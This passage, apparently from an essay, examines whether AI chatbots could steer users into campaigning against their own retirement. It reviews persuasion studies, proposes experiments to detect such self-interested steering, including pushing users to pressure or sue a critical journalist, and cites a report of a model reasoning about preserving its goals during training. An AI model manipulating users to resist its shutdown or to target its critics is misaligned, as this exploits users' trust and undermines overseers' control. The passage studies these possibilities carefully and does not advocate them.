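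Changes in opinion did not predict changes in behavior. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and those that raised support for a petition most were no better than the rest at getting signatures (the correlation was 0.05). Facts about the issue changed opinions most, but in the second experiment they were the least effective of eight ways to get a signature. They added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a model free to mix all the methods. Getting people to make a concrete plan or commit step by step also worked better than facts.

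Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while conduct changed mainly among those who already had. Users attached to a chatbot already support it, so they might be easy to mobilise if it suggested signing a petition to save it. This is an inference, because no participant talked to a model that advocated for itself.

Results were similar for donations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers, all communicating by text. Each of the 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than a comparison group, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months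 later, they found no detectable effect from either.

In the same project's separate experiments on opinion, AI models shifted people's views on British policy issues more than champion debaters did. That effect shrank from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The effect of one conversation seems to fade, but someone with a companion chatbot may talk to it every evening. The researchers also note that persuasion can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, whereas their participants were talking to strangers.

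Both projects paid people to take part, and the actions took little effort. Signing a petition takes a minute and risks emails at worst, while suing a journalist takes money and months of work. More importantly, the researchers had instructed the models to persuade. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can move people to act when told to, but they are not evidence that a chatbot tries to do so without being told.

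### What would show direction by the model

A good test would record whether the user or the chatbot first proposes advocacy. Researchers could have people, or programs simulating users, talk to a chatbot about everyday matters and mention in passing that its company will retire it next month. The users would not ask for anything, and the researchers would count how often the chatbot brought up a petition, a letter or a public post. In comparison conversations, the user would mention that a rival company was retiring its model, or that the council was closing a library. Proposing petitions just as often for the library would indicate a general tendency to help, while proposing them far more often for itself would indicate that the chatbot was steering its users.

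The researchers should also vary the user's attitude. A sycophantic model would offer to help an upset user fight the retirement, and would agree with a user who was glad about it. A model that directs people would try to change the glad user's mind. To measure how the model treats critics, the researchers could have some users mention a journalist who wants it shut down, and record whether it suggests replying to her article, complaining to her employer or filing a lawsuit.

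Researchers would also have to rule out other explanations for the model's suggestion. Each conversation should start with no memory of earlier ones, so that no seed prompt could influence it. The researchers should write the model's standing instructions themselves or leave them out, because otherwise a company's instruction could be mistaken for the model's initiative. Finally, they could have consenting volunteers talk to versions of the model that do and don't make the suggestion, and compare how many in each group take the suggested action.

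A model that passed every stage would have directed its users, but it might still have no aims. It could have learned to plead for its life from the many stories in which machines do so. Evidence about its aims has to come from elsewhere, such as its written reasoning. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models, apparently to protect goals it thinks its developers want. This makes it slightly more plausible that a model would be concerned about its successor, but the reasoning was about training, not recruiting users.

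Campaigners could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing their complete conversations with GPT-4o from the days before they first posted. People proud of their chatbot's part might be more willing to do this than people embarrassed by it, which would bias the sample, but the conversations would still show whether the model ever brought up campaigning first. Researchers who want to run the experiment on GPT-4o have until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI ends developers' access. The versions still available may not behave like the one ChatGPT used in the spring of 2025.
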